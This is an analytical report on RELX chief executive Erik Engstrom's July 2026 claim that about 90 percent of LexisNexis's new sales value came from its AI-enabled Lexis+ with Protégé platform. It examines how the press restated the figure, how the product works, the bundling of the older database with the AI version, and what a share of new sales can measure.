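# LexisNexis's statement that AI products make up 90 percent of its new sales

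## LexisNexis, its parent RELX and the July 2026 statement

LexisNexis Legal & Professional sells legal information and the software that lawyers use to search it and, more recently, to write from it. It belongs to RELX, which is listed in London, Amsterdam and New York. On 23 July 2026, the day RELX published its half-year results, RELX chief executive Erik Engstrom told analysts that about 90 percent of the value of LexisNexis's new sales so far that year had come from a platform with artificial intelligence built in. The trade press reported the figure within days, but changed it considerably.

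### What LexisNexis sells, and to whom

A legal research database is a searchable collection of the texts lawyers use to make their arguments, including court decisions, statutes, court rules and specialist commentary. RELX (2026), in an overview for investors dated August 2026, counts more than 144 million case-law documents in the American part of the LexisNexis collection. It also lists about 4 million statutes and some 70 million historical records that show how laws read at earlier dates. The material comes from more than 3,000 courts in many formats. Editors add summaries and headnotes (short statements of the points of law that a case decided) and link each document to related ones. Much of the underlying law is public, so subscribers mostly pay to have it in one place, up to date and connected. The company's headline count of more than 200 billion documents and records also includes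 news and public records, and court decisions are a tiny fraction of it.

A court decision can lose its legal force while its text stays the same. If a lawyer finds a 1998 judgment that supports a client's position, but a higher court overruled it in 2011, nothing in the 1998 text will show that, and an argument built on it may fail in court. Lawyers use a citator to check whether a case is still good law. It lists the later cases and statutes that refer to the case and shows how later courts treated it, for instance whether they followed or overruled it. LexisNexis's citator is called Shepard's, and RELX says its citation network has more than 170 billion connections.

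Law firms and corporate legal departments bring in around 70 percent of the revenue. Most of the rest comes from government bodies, law schools and companies that want news and business data. Engstrom says in the call transcript, RELX's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026), that there are "many tens of thousands" of institutional customers and many hundreds of thousands of individual users. North America accounts for 68 percent of the revenue. RELX ranks itself second in the United States, where its best-known competitor is Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database.

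These customers usually subscribe rather than pay by the search. According to RELX's undated *LexisNexis Legal & Professional FAQ*, the company sells mainly subscriptions that cover a whole organisation, most of them for several years. Subscriptions account for 84 percent of the Legal division's revenue in the slides for the July results, RELX's *First half results 2026* (2026). So at any given time, most customers are in the middle of a contract rather than signing one.

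In 2023 LexisNexis began selling a version of its platform with language models built in. A language model is software that has learned patterns from a large body of text and produces new text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It processes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and AI developers commonly bill by the token. The current platform, Lexis+ with Protégé, combines the research database with an assistant that runs on language models.

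### RELX's four divisions

LexisNexis Legal & Professional makes up RELX's Legal division. RELX's Risk division also sells products under the LexisNexis brand, including a fraud-detection network, but the 90 percent figure does not cover them. The table gives each division's size and underlying growth, which excludes currency movements, acquisitions, disposals and print.

| Division | What it sells | Revenue, first half 2026 | Underlying growth, first half 2025 | Underlying growth, first half 2026 |
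|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Data and scoring tools for insurers, banks and others who need to assess fraud or credit | £1,810m | 8% | 8% |
| Scientific, Technical & Medical | Research journals, scientific databases and medical reference | £1,370m | 5% | 6% |
| Legal | Legal research, analytics and news | £959m | 9% | 10% |
| Exhibitions | Trade shows | £575m | 8% | 6% |

This is the basis for calling Legal the "fastest-growing" division, and the description is accurate. Legal also grew fastest in pounds as reported (7 percent) and at constant exchange rates (9 percent). It was already ahead in the first half of 2025. Legal accounts for about a fifth of RELX's revenue and an eighth of its adjusted operating profit. Risk grew more slowly but added slightly more revenue in pounds, because it is nearly twice Legal's size.

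The group as a whole grew 7 percent in the half-year. It grew at the same rate over the first nine months, according to dpa-AFX's *RELX PLC 9-month Underlying Revenue Rises; Confirms FY26 Outlook* (2026), a news agency report from October.

### What Engstrom said on the call

RELX's investors had reason to watch for news about AI, because the group's shares had fallen more than 14 percent in early February after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, unveiled a product for legal work. The shares rose 2.6 percent on the July results but were still 35 percent lower than a year earlier, the Reuters journalist Sandle reported the same day in *RELX's growth accelerates in scientific and legal units*.

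On the call, Barclays analyst Nick Dempsey asked how much of the Legal division's growth came from moving customers onto the AI platform for the first time, and how much came from customers who had already moved and were now paying for extras, such as connecting the assistant to their own documents.

Engstrom said that new sales were now "almost exclusively" of Lexis+ with Protégé, the AI-enabled platform, and that "we're running pretty much like 90% of the value of new sales". A year earlier, Engstrom recalled, the company had spoken of the "vast majority" of new sales value. Engstrom put the platform's share of renewals at roughly three quarters of their value.

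Dempsey had asked how the division's growth divides between two kinds of spending. Engstrom did not answer that and instead gave the platform's share of new sales. Engstrom did not claim that AI accounts for 90 percent of LexisNexis's growth or revenue, though a listener could easily think so. In the same answer, Engstrom called new sales "a small part of the overall revenue of the company".

The figure is also approximate. Engstrom's phrase "pretty much like" suggests he was rounding, and elsewhere on the call he gave the Legal division's subscription share as 85 percent, when it was 84 percent in the slides. The true figure could be a couple of points above or below 90. Engstrom also didn't explain whether "new sales" covered the whole Legal division, including its news and business products, or only the research platform that Dempsey had asked about.

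RELX's written results material is much less specific about new sales. The slides describe new sales in the Legal division as "strong" but don't give AI's share of them, and none of the financial tables in the slides has a line for new sales. Nick Luff, the chief financial officer, told an analyst on the call that RELX describes revenue growth as "strong" when it is 6 percent or more, but he gave no such threshold for new sales. RELX (2026) also posted a summary of its results release online, which describes new sales as "strong" and omits the 90 percent figure. The August overview for investors also omits the figure, although it runs to more than sixty slides and covers the legal business at length.

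### LexisNexis's own version

LexisNexis itself got the figure into print on 23 July, the day of the results. Sean Fitzpatrick, who runs the legal business, said in an interview with Legal IT Insider, a legal technology trade publication, that 90 percent of new business came from "AI related products" (*LexisNexis posts fastest growth in its history, powered by AI products*). A company press release dated the same day repeated the claim as 90 percent of "new business", without the qualifiers "roughly" or "pretty much" (LexisNexis, 2026).

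Engstrom's share is for one platform, while Fitzpatrick's is for all AI-related products. Fitzpatrick told Legal IT Insider that the Protégé brand now covers 15 generative AI products, including Intelligize and PatentSight, with Lexis+ with Protégé as the main driver. A wider group of products cannot have a smaller share of the same total, so Fitzpatrick's number should be at least as high as Engstrom's. Perhaps the other products sell too little to change a round figure, but it seems at least as likely that both men were describing the same internal number in different ways. "New business" is also vaguer than "the value of new sales", since it could mean money, contracts or customers.

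The press release also cites the 90 percent figure as proof that lawyers increasingly regard AI as essential to legal practice. The figure is not enough to show this, because it depends on what the company offers as well as on what buyers want. If nearly everything offered to new customers includes AI, nearly everything they buy will include it too.

The FAQ page has another wording, evidently an earlier one, in which "a majority" of new sales and renewal revenue "includes AI functionality". This is the loosest of the wordings, because a contract could meet it even if AI were only a minor part of what the customer bought.

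### How the press retold it

Sandle's Reuters report did not mention the 90 percent. The most widely repeated version began with an article in the legal trade publication Global Legal Post. *LexisNexis posts 10% H1 revenue jump as AI drives growth* stayed close to what was said on the call, keeping "around" and "the value of new sales", but it changed Engstrom's single platform to "AI-enabled products". It also mistakenly said that "underlying revenue" had grown to £959 million. That figure is reported revenue, which rose 7 percent in pounds, from £900 million. The 10 percent is the underlying growth rate and should not be used in calculations with the reported figure.

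Four days after the call, Karpmyr (2026) reported in *Lexisnexis*, an article for the Swedish legal daily Dagens Juridik, that AI products make up 90 percent of new sales. The article credited the Global Legal Post but left out the words "value" and "around". It also quoted Engstrom as calling this a very positive trend. Engstrom had used those words earlier in the call, when he told George Webb of Morgan Stanley that the number of users was growing faster than the number of customer institutions, and usage faster still. The Global Legal Post had quoted that remark correctly, directly below the 90 percent figure, which is probably why Karpmyr connected the two.

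Later the same day the business site Realtid ran its own article, *AI tar över juridiken* (Colliander, 2026), which cites both of the earlier ones. Its headline translates as "AI is taking over the law: 9 in 10 choose the new technology". The text of the article is more accurate and gives the figure as nine in ten kronor of new sales. The headline is about people, and nobody at RELX had said that nine in ten people choose AI. If one large firm signs for £900,000 of the AI platform and nine small firms spend £100,000 between them on an older product, AI has 90 percent of the sales value and one customer in ten. The headline also makes a figure about one company's new contracts seem to apply to lawyers in general.

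Colliander added that Engstrom had described the 90 percent as a clear sign of where the legal business is heading. Nothing in the transcript is that strong. Engstrom did call new sales an important indicator of momentum and, over time, a driver of growth, but warned that they "might not even be a big indicator" of the next 12 months. Both Swedish articles place the call on a Friday, but it took place on a Thursday. This minor shared error suggests that the second article took its account from the first.

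### An information company or a legal tech company

Both Swedish articles also call LexisNexis a "legal tech" company, a label that usually refers to firms selling software for legal work. RELX instead describes itself with the standard phrase "provider of information-based analytics and decision tools", repeated in its *Fast Facts* (2026).

On the July call, Will Packer of BNP Paribas asked how RELX's legal tools compared with those of Harvey and Legora, two young companies that sell AI software to lawyers, and requested comparable figures on usage or revenue. Engstrom gave no such figures and instead described two separate markets, one for legal information in the United States, worth around $5 billion, and one for legal technology software, worth around $25 billion. Engstrom described RELX as "an information-based company" that puts AI tools on top of its content, and said it had no plans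 to compete directly with the software firms.

Engstrom's distinction is convenient for a company facing questions about fast-growing software rivals, because it places those rivals mostly in a different market. LexisNexis's own FAQ draws the line less firmly. It says the business has evolved from electronic research into an "integrated legal workflow, analytics and decision platform", and it attributes about 60 percent of revenue to analytics, decision tools and workflow, up from 25 percent in 2021. RELX's website therefore offers some support for the label the Swedish journalists used, although RELX avoids it.

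## What LexisNexis counts as an AI product

In RELX's transcript of the July call, Engstrom names Lexis+ with Protégé but does not define "AI product." What the 90 percent figure means therefore depends on what is in that package, and much of the package is older than its language models.

### From Lexis Advance to Lexis+ with Protégé

In September 2025, Mike Walsh, then chief executive of the Legal division, described the product line in a conversation hosted by the bank J.P. Morgan and transcribed in RELX's *Legal in an AI World* (2025). The table follows his account up to 2025, and its 2026 entries come from two company press releases, LexisNexis' *General Availability of Lexis+ with Protégé Sets New Standard* (2026) and a release of 7 May (LexisNexis (2026)).

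| Date | Product | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | Lexis Advance | Electronic search of cases, statutes and commentary |
| 2020 | Lexis+ | One interface for research, legal news, practical guidance, brief checking and analytics |
| 2023 | Lexis+ AI | Language models that answer questions in prose, draft documents and summarise them |
| January 2025 | Protégé | An assistant inside Lexis+ AI that adapts to the user and can draw on the customer's own documents |
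| October 2025 | Protégé General AI | General-purpose models and open-web research on the same platform |
| February 2026 | Lexis+ with Protégé | The successor to Lexis+ AI, with a much larger set of ready-made workflows |
| May 2026 | Protégé Work | Selection of a workflow to suit a request, a visible plan, and execution of the steps |

Lexis Advance was a product for looking things up. LexisNexis built or bought separate analytics tools around it, largely using extractive AI, which finds and ranks existing text. Lexis+ combined these tools in one interface. A lawyer could upload a brief and get a list of relevant cases missing from it, but the software did not write new text.

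When LexisNexis extended Lexis+ AI to American law schools, it listed the main functions as conversational search, drafting, summaries and document analysis. A common task for lawyers is comparing a rule across all fifty American states. In its January 2026 price schedule for large legal customers, LexisNexis (2026) still lists ready-made "50 State Surveys" among the documents a subscriber can open. Protégé can now write a survey to order, covering only the states the user picks, with clickable citations to statutes and administrative codes. Simon (2026), a law firm research director, describes this feature in *LexisNexis Semiannual Update January 2025*, a report on a call between LexisNexis and a committee of the American Association of Law Libraries.

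Walsh said that when Protégé arrived, existing Lexis+ AI subscribers received a basic version without having to buy it separately, but some functions, such as the connection to a firm's own documents, cost extra. LexisNexis says General AI followed in October 2025 and gave subscribers direct access to general-purpose models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

It is debatable how new Lexis+ with Protégé was. LawSites' *LexisNexis Launches Lexis+ with Protégé, Replacing Lexis+ AI* (2026) relays the company's position that it was more than Lexis+ AI under a new name, and lists real additions, including more than 300 workflows (preset sequences of steps for jobs such as drafting a motion to dismiss) and a tool that lets firms build their own without writing code. But LexisNexis says on its product page, *Lexis+ with Protégé*, that it "renamed" Lexis+ AI in February 2026.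 The continuity matters more for the sales figure, because Engstrom named both products together when he recalled the previous year's "vast majority", so a 2025 sale of Lexis+ AI and a 2026 sale of Lexis+ with Protégé both count as AI sales.

Launch announcements also don't reliably show what customers had at a given date. In the May release, LexisNexis presented shared online workrooms and a document store that handles audio and video as parts of its expanded platform. In a release of 5 August, it listed both as "coming soon". The August versions may have been more advanced, or the May ones may have reached only some customers. Either way, firms that signed contracts in the first half of 2026 were buying a product that was still changing and that partly consisted of promised features.

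### How the system answers a research question

A lawyer might ask LexisNexis's software whether a Texas employer can enforce a non-compete agreement against an employee it has dismissed. The company's press releases, product pages and executives have described the steps the software takes to answer such a question. Outsiders cannot inspect the software, so these steps are known only from the company's own account.

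The software has to identify the kind of request it has received. In an October 2026 release, LexisNexis described a layer called the "agent harness", which selects the sources, specialised agents and models for a task and carries the context from one step to the next. For the Texas question, it should select Texas cases and statutes over, say, a contract-drafting tool. Simon reports that in a mode called Guided Research, the lawyer can see the research plan and change its main questions before the search runs. A lawyer who notices that the plan omits the reason for the dismissal can add it. Simon advises librarians to train users to question the plan instead of passively accepting the results.

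Next, the software searches for documents relevant to the question and gives them to the model to base its answer on, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis uses it because a language model alone has no information newer than its training data and can produce plausible names for cases that don't exist. Walsh said that the search runs on the company's own platform and that the answers rest only on its own vetted content.

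LexisNexis does much of the work for this step before anyone asks a question. It converts court documents from various formats, including paper, into a common one. It also has to recognise different spellings of the same name. Walsh said the law firm Quinn Emanuel's name, for example, appears in 75 spellings. If these weren't matched, a search for the firm's cases would miss some of them. The search can also use editors' headnotes and the links between documents.

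Neither Walsh nor the October release explains how the software ranks the documents it finds or how many it passes to the model. These details matter because if the search misses a controlling Texas Supreme Court decision, the model may write a fluent answer from the lower-court cases it received, and nothing in the answer will show that the decision is missing.

The system also chooses the model automatically. Walsh said in 2025 that a user might be using any of fourteen models. Luff said on the July 2026 call that the system chooses by use case and by step, which also limits token costs. So one model might interpret the Texas question and another write the answer. The October release lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alongside "purpose-built legal AI models". In August the company had described its own legal models as still on the way, so these were probably new. Fitzpatrick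 told Legal IT Insider that LexisNexis uses whichever model gives the customer the best answer, but didn't say how the company measures that.

The selected model then writes an answer from the retrieved passages and cites them. It may still overlook an exception or cite a real case for a proposition that the case does not support.

LexisNexis then checks the citations. Shepard's Verify, which it announced in May 2026, finds the legal citations in a text, looks them up in the company's collection and flags any it cannot confirm exist. This should catch a case the model has invented, but a real case will pass even if the court held the opposite of what the answer claims. The Shepard's citator checks whether a real case is still good law. Neither check establishes that a case supports the sentence it follows, so the lawyer has to read the case to confirm that.

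The system links each citation to the original document, which makes the reading easier. Walsh also described an audit trail that sets out the logic and the sources used. He told the bank's clients that hallucinations (false or invented statements by a model) were "basically not an issue for us" because of these layers of protection. The protections are a good reason to expect fewer invented cases than from a chatbot with no legal database. But Walsh gave no error rate, and the protections alone don't establish one.

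General AI, by contrast, combines the open web, the customer's documents and LexisNexis's own content, according to LexisNexis. The January price schedule lists "General AI" and "General AI with LexisNexis Content" separately, which implies that a user can ask a general model a question without using the legal database. The assurance that every answer comes from vetted legal sources evidently cannot apply to that option. Walsh said the company applies its own filters and citation checks to open-web results, which is weaker protection than searching only its own collection.

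### Bringing in a firm's own documents

Lawyers usually draft a new document, such as a non-compete agreement, from one their firm has used before. The best examples may be in the firm's document management system, the archive where it keeps contracts, briefs and letters. LexisNexis bought Henchman, whose software connects to these systems, so Protégé can search the firm's past work as well as the LexisNexis collection, and draft in the firm's style or on its templates.

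Users can also upload material to a store called the Vault. Simon reports that by December 2025 the system could compare up to three deposition transcripts (records of witnesses' sworn testimony before trial), point out contradictions, and write complete first drafts of contracts from documents in the Vault or the firm's archive. In May 2026 LexisNexis announced a limit of 100,000 documents per Vault. LawSites' *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé, Adding Agentic Skills, Collaboration Workrooms* (2026) describes that as enough for substantial lawsuits and transactions. The results link to the exact passage or spreadsheet row, so a lawyer can check an uploaded contract much as they would a court decision.

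Law firms owe their clients confidentiality, so they need to control who can read these files. The May release gives customers the option to hold their own encryption keys and revoke access. LexisNexis said that some of the hundred largest American law firms were already using it.

When Protégé summarises a firm's own depositions, the customer supplies the text and an outside developer often supplies the language model. LexisNexis supplies the software that connects them and the security around it, so the usual description of the company as a seller of legal information doesn't fully cover this service. Revenue from the service still counts as AI platform revenue, even if the user never opens a case from the legal database.

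### What "agentic" means

Walsh distinguished an "answer engine", which takes a question and returns a reply, from a "goal directed system". The second kind, an agentic system, takes a goal, plans the steps, uses tools such as search or document comparison, and delivers a result, with a person supervising. For the Texas dispute, the lawyer might ask for a draft letter to the former employee. The system would have to find the law, extract the relevant clause from the employment contract, write the letter and check its citations.

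Protégé Work, announced in May 2026, is the clearest example of an AI product in the company's descriptions. The user states an objective or selects a "skill", a packaged procedure for a repeatable task such as comparing contracts or reviewing documents before a takeover. The software shows a plan, carries it out and produces a document for review. Some of the skills come from Anthropic. Fitzpatrick told Legal IT Insider that LexisNexis can rebuild Anthropic's skills inside Protégé so they draw on LexisNexis's legal content.

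LexisNexis had used the word "agentic" well before that. Walsh described the Protégé of January 2025 as the first large-scale agentic platform on the market, but in the same conversation he said that the opportunities so far lay in "relatively simple and singular tasks" such as drafting an email or summarising a document. In late 2025, LexisNexis unveiled an agent for Microsoft's office software that can join meetings and flag issues. Simon's report calls it LexisNexis's first autonomous legal agent. When Lexis+ with Protégé went on general sale in February 2026, LawSites still listed workflows that plan and execute complex legal work autonomously as "coming soon".

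Customers who bought "agentic AI" in early 2025 could therefore have received quite different software from those who bought it in mid-2026. The label does not affect the 90 percent figure, because LexisNexis counts a sale of the platform whether or not the customer runs a multi-step task on it.

### Sales near the boundary

Every sale of Lexis+ with Protégé includes the older research product. The LexisNexis product page *Lexis+ AI*, which now describes the renamed platform, lists primary law, specialist commentary, practical guidance, Shepard's and the AI tools. Engstrom spoke of the value of new sales "coming from the AI enabled platform" and, for renewals, of the "package". The natural reading is that LexisNexis counts the whole contract as an AI sale. Suppose a firm would pay $60,000 a year for Lexis+ but signs for the AI version at $75,000. On that reading, AI sales rise by $75,000,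 though the firm pays only $15,000 more than it would have for Lexis+.

LexisNexis might be able to make a finer division. Its contract form for state and local governments, *Amendment Lexis/Lexis+/Lexis+AI for State/Local Government* (2025), gives separate product numbers to news, law reviews and practical guidance. But any division would require judging which component persuaded the customer. A firm that chose LexisNexis over Westlaw for the AI assistant might not have bought the database otherwise, in which case the $15,000 would understate the assistant's part in the sale.

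Engstrom's measure also counts in full a firm that buys the package but never opens the assistant. LexisNexis does log use of the assistant. *Lexis+ AI How Chargebacks Work*, its Canadian guide for law firms that pass research costs on to their clients, sets out which actions the system records as an AI question, a draft or a summary. The company can presumably tell which customers have paid for the assistant without using it, but Engstrom did not give that breakdown in July.

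What counts as an AI sale can also change when LexisNexis connects an older product to the platform. On the July call, Goldman Sachs analyst Adam Berlin asked for a recent example of something customers pay for beyond the basic upgrade. Luff named Lex Machina, which uses data from past lawsuits to help lawyers judge whether to take a case and how long it might last. LexisNexis had recently integrated it into Lexis+ with Protégé. If a firm used to buy such analytics separately and now buys them through the AI platform, the platform's share of sales rises even though the firm's needs haven't changed. It is unclear how often this happens, and Luff did not say whether Lex Machina contracts signed outside the platform count as AI sales.

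Fitzpatrick's broader phrase, "AI related products", raises the same problem across the 15 products that carry the Protégé name. These include Intelligize, a research service for company filings, and PatentSight, a patent analytics service. In May 2026 LexisNexis (2026) announced an assistant for PatentSight that answers plain-language questions about tens of millions of patent records. If a company buys PatentSight for its patent data and gets the assistant with it, the purchase probably counts as an AI sale under Fitzpatrick's wording. It does not count under Engstrom's, because PatentSight is not the Lexis+ platform. The broader count is easier to increase, because LexisNexis can add the Protégé name to products faster than customers change what they buy.

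Extractive AI is the oldest of these difficulties. LexisNexis says on its page for Lexis+, the version without Protégé, that the product uses "advanced AI technologies across the entire platform". Its examples include Lexis Answers, which responds to questions in ordinary language, and Document Analysis, which finds authorities missing from an uploaded brief. If any use of AI were enough to make something an AI product, Lexis+ would count too, and the share of new sales would be close to 100 percent whichever version customers chose.

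Engstrom evidently used a narrower definition, since he contrasted the AI-enabled platform with the rest of new sales. The January price schedule similarly lists drafting, summaries and questions put to a language model under "Lexis+ AI", and lists Brief Analysis, Shepard's and reports on judges and courts elsewhere. LexisNexis seems to count products with generative AI built in, though its marketing uses "AI" for much more.

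LexisNexis's *Our simplest and most flexible plans ever* lists an Australian plan for small firms, Protégé Foundational Workflows, which provides drafting, document analysis and custom workflows for $138 a month. The plan includes none of the company's authoritative legal content and draws on general web content and the user's own documents, so a sale under the Protégé brand is not always a sale of legal information. It is plainly an AI product, and Fitzpatrick's wording would cover it. It is less clear that Engstrom's platform figure would, because the plan carries the Protégé name but does not include the Lexis+ database.

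### Whether customers can still buy the database without generative AI

The 90 percent would be largely a result of packaging if LexisNexis had stopped selling its database without a language model.

It had not done so for small American firms. In January 2026, LexisNexis' *Start with a plan that suits your firm*, its online price list for new customers, offered three Lexis+ plans, from state case law at $128 a month to a fifty-state package at $494. The company listed Lexis+ AI separately, with pricing on request, and said it contained everything in Lexis+ and added generative AI.

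Lexis+ remained on sale after Lexis+ with Protégé replaced Lexis+ AI. In late August 2026, a month after Engstrom's statement, LexisNexis was still marketing Lexis+ with its own free trial and presented Protégé as a generative layer that customers could add. It described Lexis+ as suitable for firms of every size, corporate legal departments and government. Its business-news service also has AI and non-AI versions, both available online, according to LexisNexis's *Flexible pricing to fit your research needs*.

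*LexisNexis Pricing* (Pajkovic, 2026), a guide published by the rival software firm Spellbook, also reports that Lexis+ with Protégé is not included in any basic plan and needs a separate quotation. The guide is unreliable on the details. It marks several Lexis+ plans as having "AI tools included", which may refer to the older extractive tools, and it gives a reported price range of $128 to $494 for Lexis+ with Protégé. Those are the lowest and highest prices that LexisNexis listed in January for plans *without* generative AI, so Pajkovic probably confused the two products. The guide does agree with LexisNexis's pages that Lexis+ is available without generative AI.

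LexisNexis has no public price list for larger customers. The January list refers anyone who needs three or more seats to the sales department, and the Lexis+ page does the same for mid-sized and large firms. These customers can ask for Lexis+ alone, but they have to negotiate the terms. Simon advises librarians to ask LexisNexis for separate prices for the base platform and the add-ons, which suggests that quotations don't always make the division clear.

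Some signs suggest that customers are under pressure to take the AI version. A sponsored article in Above the Law, a legal news site, describes LexisNexis and Westlaw as "pushing hard" to move firms to their AI products. This is weak evidence, because the sponsor, Research Contract Consultants, has an interest in making firms worry about their research contracts. But it fits Engstrom's account on the July call, in which conversion to the AI platform is the starting point for future growth.

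Law librarians have objected to LexisNexis's bundling before. In 2018 their association accused the company of unfair business practices. *The Law Librarians Revolt* (O'Grady, 2018) connected the accusation with the company's habit of tying a growing number of products together in contract negotiations. *For Law Librarians and Firms, LexisNexis Dispute Could Have Serious Ramifications* (Lambert, 2018) compared the situation to finding the perfect refrigerator and learning that you must buy an expensive licence first. The dispute predates generative AI, so it can't show how LexisNexis sells Protégé today, but it does show that a product can be on sale without being easy to buy separately.

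LexisNexis still sells plain Lexis+ plans, so AI products need not make up all of its new sales, and those plans probably account for part of the other 10 percent. At large firms, however, a discount could have nearly the same effect as withdrawing the older product. If a salesperson offers Lexis+ with Protégé for little more than Lexis+ alone, a firm has little reason to refuse the assistant, even if its lawyers don't expect to use it. LexisNexis does not publish those discounts or how often its sales staff quote a price for the database alone.

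## What a share of new sales measures

Most of LexisNexis's revenue comes from existing multi-year contracts, but the 90 percent covers only contracts that were new in the first half of 2026. Engstrom did not say in July what share of all existing contracts had moved to the AI platform. A rough estimate, based on earlier statements by RELX's executives, is 55 to 60 percent of the contracts that could move.

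### New sales, renewals, contract value and revenue

Suppose a law firm that has never used LexisNexis subscribes to Lexis+ with Protégé on 1 October 2026, for three years at £120,000 a year. This is a new sale, meaning a contract for a product the customer did not have before. The contract value is the money the firm commits to pay, which is £120,000 a year or £360,000 over the term. Revenue is the part of that money that RELX records as it provides the service: £30,000 in 2026, £120,000 in each of the next two years and £90,000 in 2029. If the firm signs for another term when the contract expires, that is a renewal.

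Suppose a firm first subscribes at the start of October 2026. It counts as a new sale in 2026, when it brings in only three months of revenue, but not in 2027, when it brings in a full year of revenue. A company's new sales and its revenue in any year therefore come largely from different customers, so AI products can make up 90 percent of new sales but a much smaller share of revenue.

A share of customers mostly reflects what small firms do, because there are more of them, while a share by value mostly reflects what large firms do.

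On the July call, Engstrom also said that over 90 percent of revenue in RELX's Risk division comes from "machine-to-machine interactions", in which a customer's computer queries RELX's automatically. That is a share of everything Risk's customers paid for, and it comes to more than £1.6 billion in the half-year. The Legal figure is a share of new sales only, and RELX does not publish the total for new sales.

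Measuring how far LexisNexis has become an AI business requires the AI platform's penetration, which is the share of all contract value that has moved to it. Renewals contribute much more to penetration than new sales do.

### How small new sales are

Subscriptions now make up 84 percent of the Legal division's revenue, up from 79 percent in the first half of 2024, according to the slides of RELX's *Legal Investor Seminar* (2024) for the earlier figure. Some of the rise may come from a change in accounting, because the earlier revenue total included print, which RELX now reports separately. Engstrom told analysts in July 2025 that the average subscription lasts three years, according to the transcript of RELX's *Half Year Results* (2025). He again called three-year terms typical that October, in RELX's *Trading Update Call* (2025).

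If contracts run for three years and expire evenly, a third come up for renewal each year. The other two thirds continue regardless of what customers think of the latest product. This is why Engstrom warned in October 2025 that faster growth would appear gradually.

Engstrom called new sales "a small part" of revenue, and Luff had described them in similar terms in February 2026, in RELX's *Full Year Results* (2026). Neither gave a figure. The division's revenue in 2025 was £1,806 million. If new sales were 2 percent of that, they would come to about £36 million a year, and the AI platform's 90 percent share to about £33 million. If they were 5 percent, the AI platform's share would be about £81 million. Both percentages are assumptions, but under either one, the new AI contracts would bring in less than a twentieth of the division's revenue.

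The same arithmetic helps explain Engstrom's warning that new sales may not be a good guide to the next 12 months. With new sales at 2 percent of revenue, even an excellent 25 percent rise in them would add only half a percent to revenue. A 3 percent increase in what existing customers pay would bring in more than all new sales combined.

New sales matter more over several years because the contracts accumulate. On the February call, Dempsey suggested that the strong new sales of 2025 would have only a modest effect on growth in 2026 but should support it in 2027, 2028 and beyond, and Luff agreed. Both executives treat new sales mainly as a sign of momentum. The AI share is informative for that purpose because it shows what LexisNexis's newest contracts are for.

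### What RELX's terms leave open

Engstrom did not define "new sales" on the July call. The most important uncertainty is whether they include extra products sold to existing customers. The slides of the 2024 seminar describe Lexis+ AI as a "platform upgrade to Lexis+" and Protégé, then still in preview, as an "add-on to Lexis+ AI". Every sale of an add-on for the AI platform is an AI sale. If RELX counts add-ons as new sales, the AI share will rise as more customers join the platform and buy them, even if new customers' preferences stay the same.

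Suppose new sales total $10, with $6 from first-time customers and $4 from add-ons. If first-time customers spend $5 of their $6 on the AI platform and every add-on is for that platform, AI makes up 90 percent of new sales but 83 percent of sales to first-time customers. The gap would be wider if add-ons made up more of the total.

It is also unclear how RELX counts a customer that upgrades mid-contract. Walsh told J.P. Morgan's clients in September 2025 that customers can buy some AI functions as modules for particular practice areas before their subscription expires. RELX could count such a purchase as a new sale, an early renewal or neither.

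"Contract value" can also mean either a contract's annual value or its total value over the full term. If two firms each pay £100,000 a year, one on a three-year contract for the AI platform and the other on a one-year contract for an older product, AI makes up half of sales by annual value. It makes up three quarters by total value, because the first firm has committed £300,000 and the second £100,000. Engstrom said in July 2025 that RELX's adoption figures were "all by contract value", but didn't say which kind. If customers sign longer contracts for the AI platform than for the older products, its share by total value will overstate its share of yearly payments.

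RELX's executives also vary their wording from year to year. Engstrom spoke of new sales "revenue" in 2024 and new sales "value" in 2026. He described penetration as a share of contract value in 2025 and as a share of revenue in July 2026. For steady subscriptions the two measures should be close, and it seems unlikely that RELX changed its method each time. But the figures come from answers to analysts' questions, so comparisons over time have to allow for loose wording.

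### The adoption record since 2024

Lexis+ AI went on commercial sale in late 2023. In July 2024, Webb asked what proportion of customers had adopted it. According to RELX's *First Half Results 2024* (2024), Engstrom answered with shares of revenue instead, saying that Lexis+ AI by then accounted for the majority of both new sales and renewals. The slides of the October 2024 seminar contain no adoption percentages, but Engstrom's later references to what "we said last year" suggest that executives gave some aloud in 2024.

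A year later, Lisa Yang of Goldman Sachs asked what percentage of customers upgrade when their contracts expire. Engstrom again answered by value rather than by number of customers, but his answer is the most useful in the record because it includes penetration. Lexis+, the earlier platform without generative AI, had reached about 80 percent penetration after about four years. Lexis+ AI had reached 20 percent after roughly one year, and he said it was following "a very, very similar trend".

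| When | AI share of new sales | AI share of renewals | AI share of all contract value |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Majority | Majority | Not stated |
| About a year after launch | Not stated | Not stated | About 20% |
| July 2025 | "Vast majority" | Majority, and rising | Similar trend to Lexis+ |
| July 2026 | About 90% | About three quarters | "Same penetration curve" as before |

The table shows that new customers moved to the AI platform sooner than existing ones, but not how much either share rose in the last year. A "vast majority" could be 80 percent or 89, so the increase to about 90 could be large or almost nothing. Engstrom used "majority" for renewals in both 2024 and 2025, which could mean any share above 50 percent.

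Renewals provide a check on the 20 percent figure. When a third of contracts expire each year and nobody switches early, a new platform can reach at most about 33 percent of existing contracts in its first year, and it needs about 60 percent of renewals to reach 20 percent. That fits Engstrom's statement in July 2024 that Lexis+ AI had a majority of renewals. The two statements came a year apart in answer to different questions, so their agreement is some reason to trust both.

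After four years, about 20 percent of contract value was still outside Lexis+, even though nearly every customer on a three-year contract had been able to switch at least once, and about a third twice. Some customers evidently renewed the older product instead. The AI platform may meet the same resistance, although Walsh said in September 2025 that its take-up had been a bit faster than that of Lexis+.

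The meaning of the percentages also depends on which contracts they cover. Engstrom said in July 2025 that Lexis+ AI in the United States covered about half of the Legal division's revenue base. He compared it with Scopus AI, a tool for searching scientific literature, which covered less than 5 percent of the base of RELX's science division and took about 18 months to reach 20 percent. Engstrom seems to have measured each product against the customers it was meant for, not against a whole division. On that reading, 20 percent for Lexis+ AI would be about 10 percent of the Legal division's revenue, while 20 percent for Scopus AI would be less than 1 percent of the science division's.

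Customer numbers have grown faster than these shares might suggest. Luff said in February 2026 that the number of customers with an "enterprise-wide" subscription to Lexis+ AI had more than doubled in a year. This roughly fits a rise in penetration from a little over 20 percent at the end of 2024 to somewhat over 40 percent at the end of 2025, but without a starting number it would also fit a rise from 5 percent to 11. A firm that first bought the product for one department and later extended it to everyone would presumably also count as an addition, although it was already a customer.

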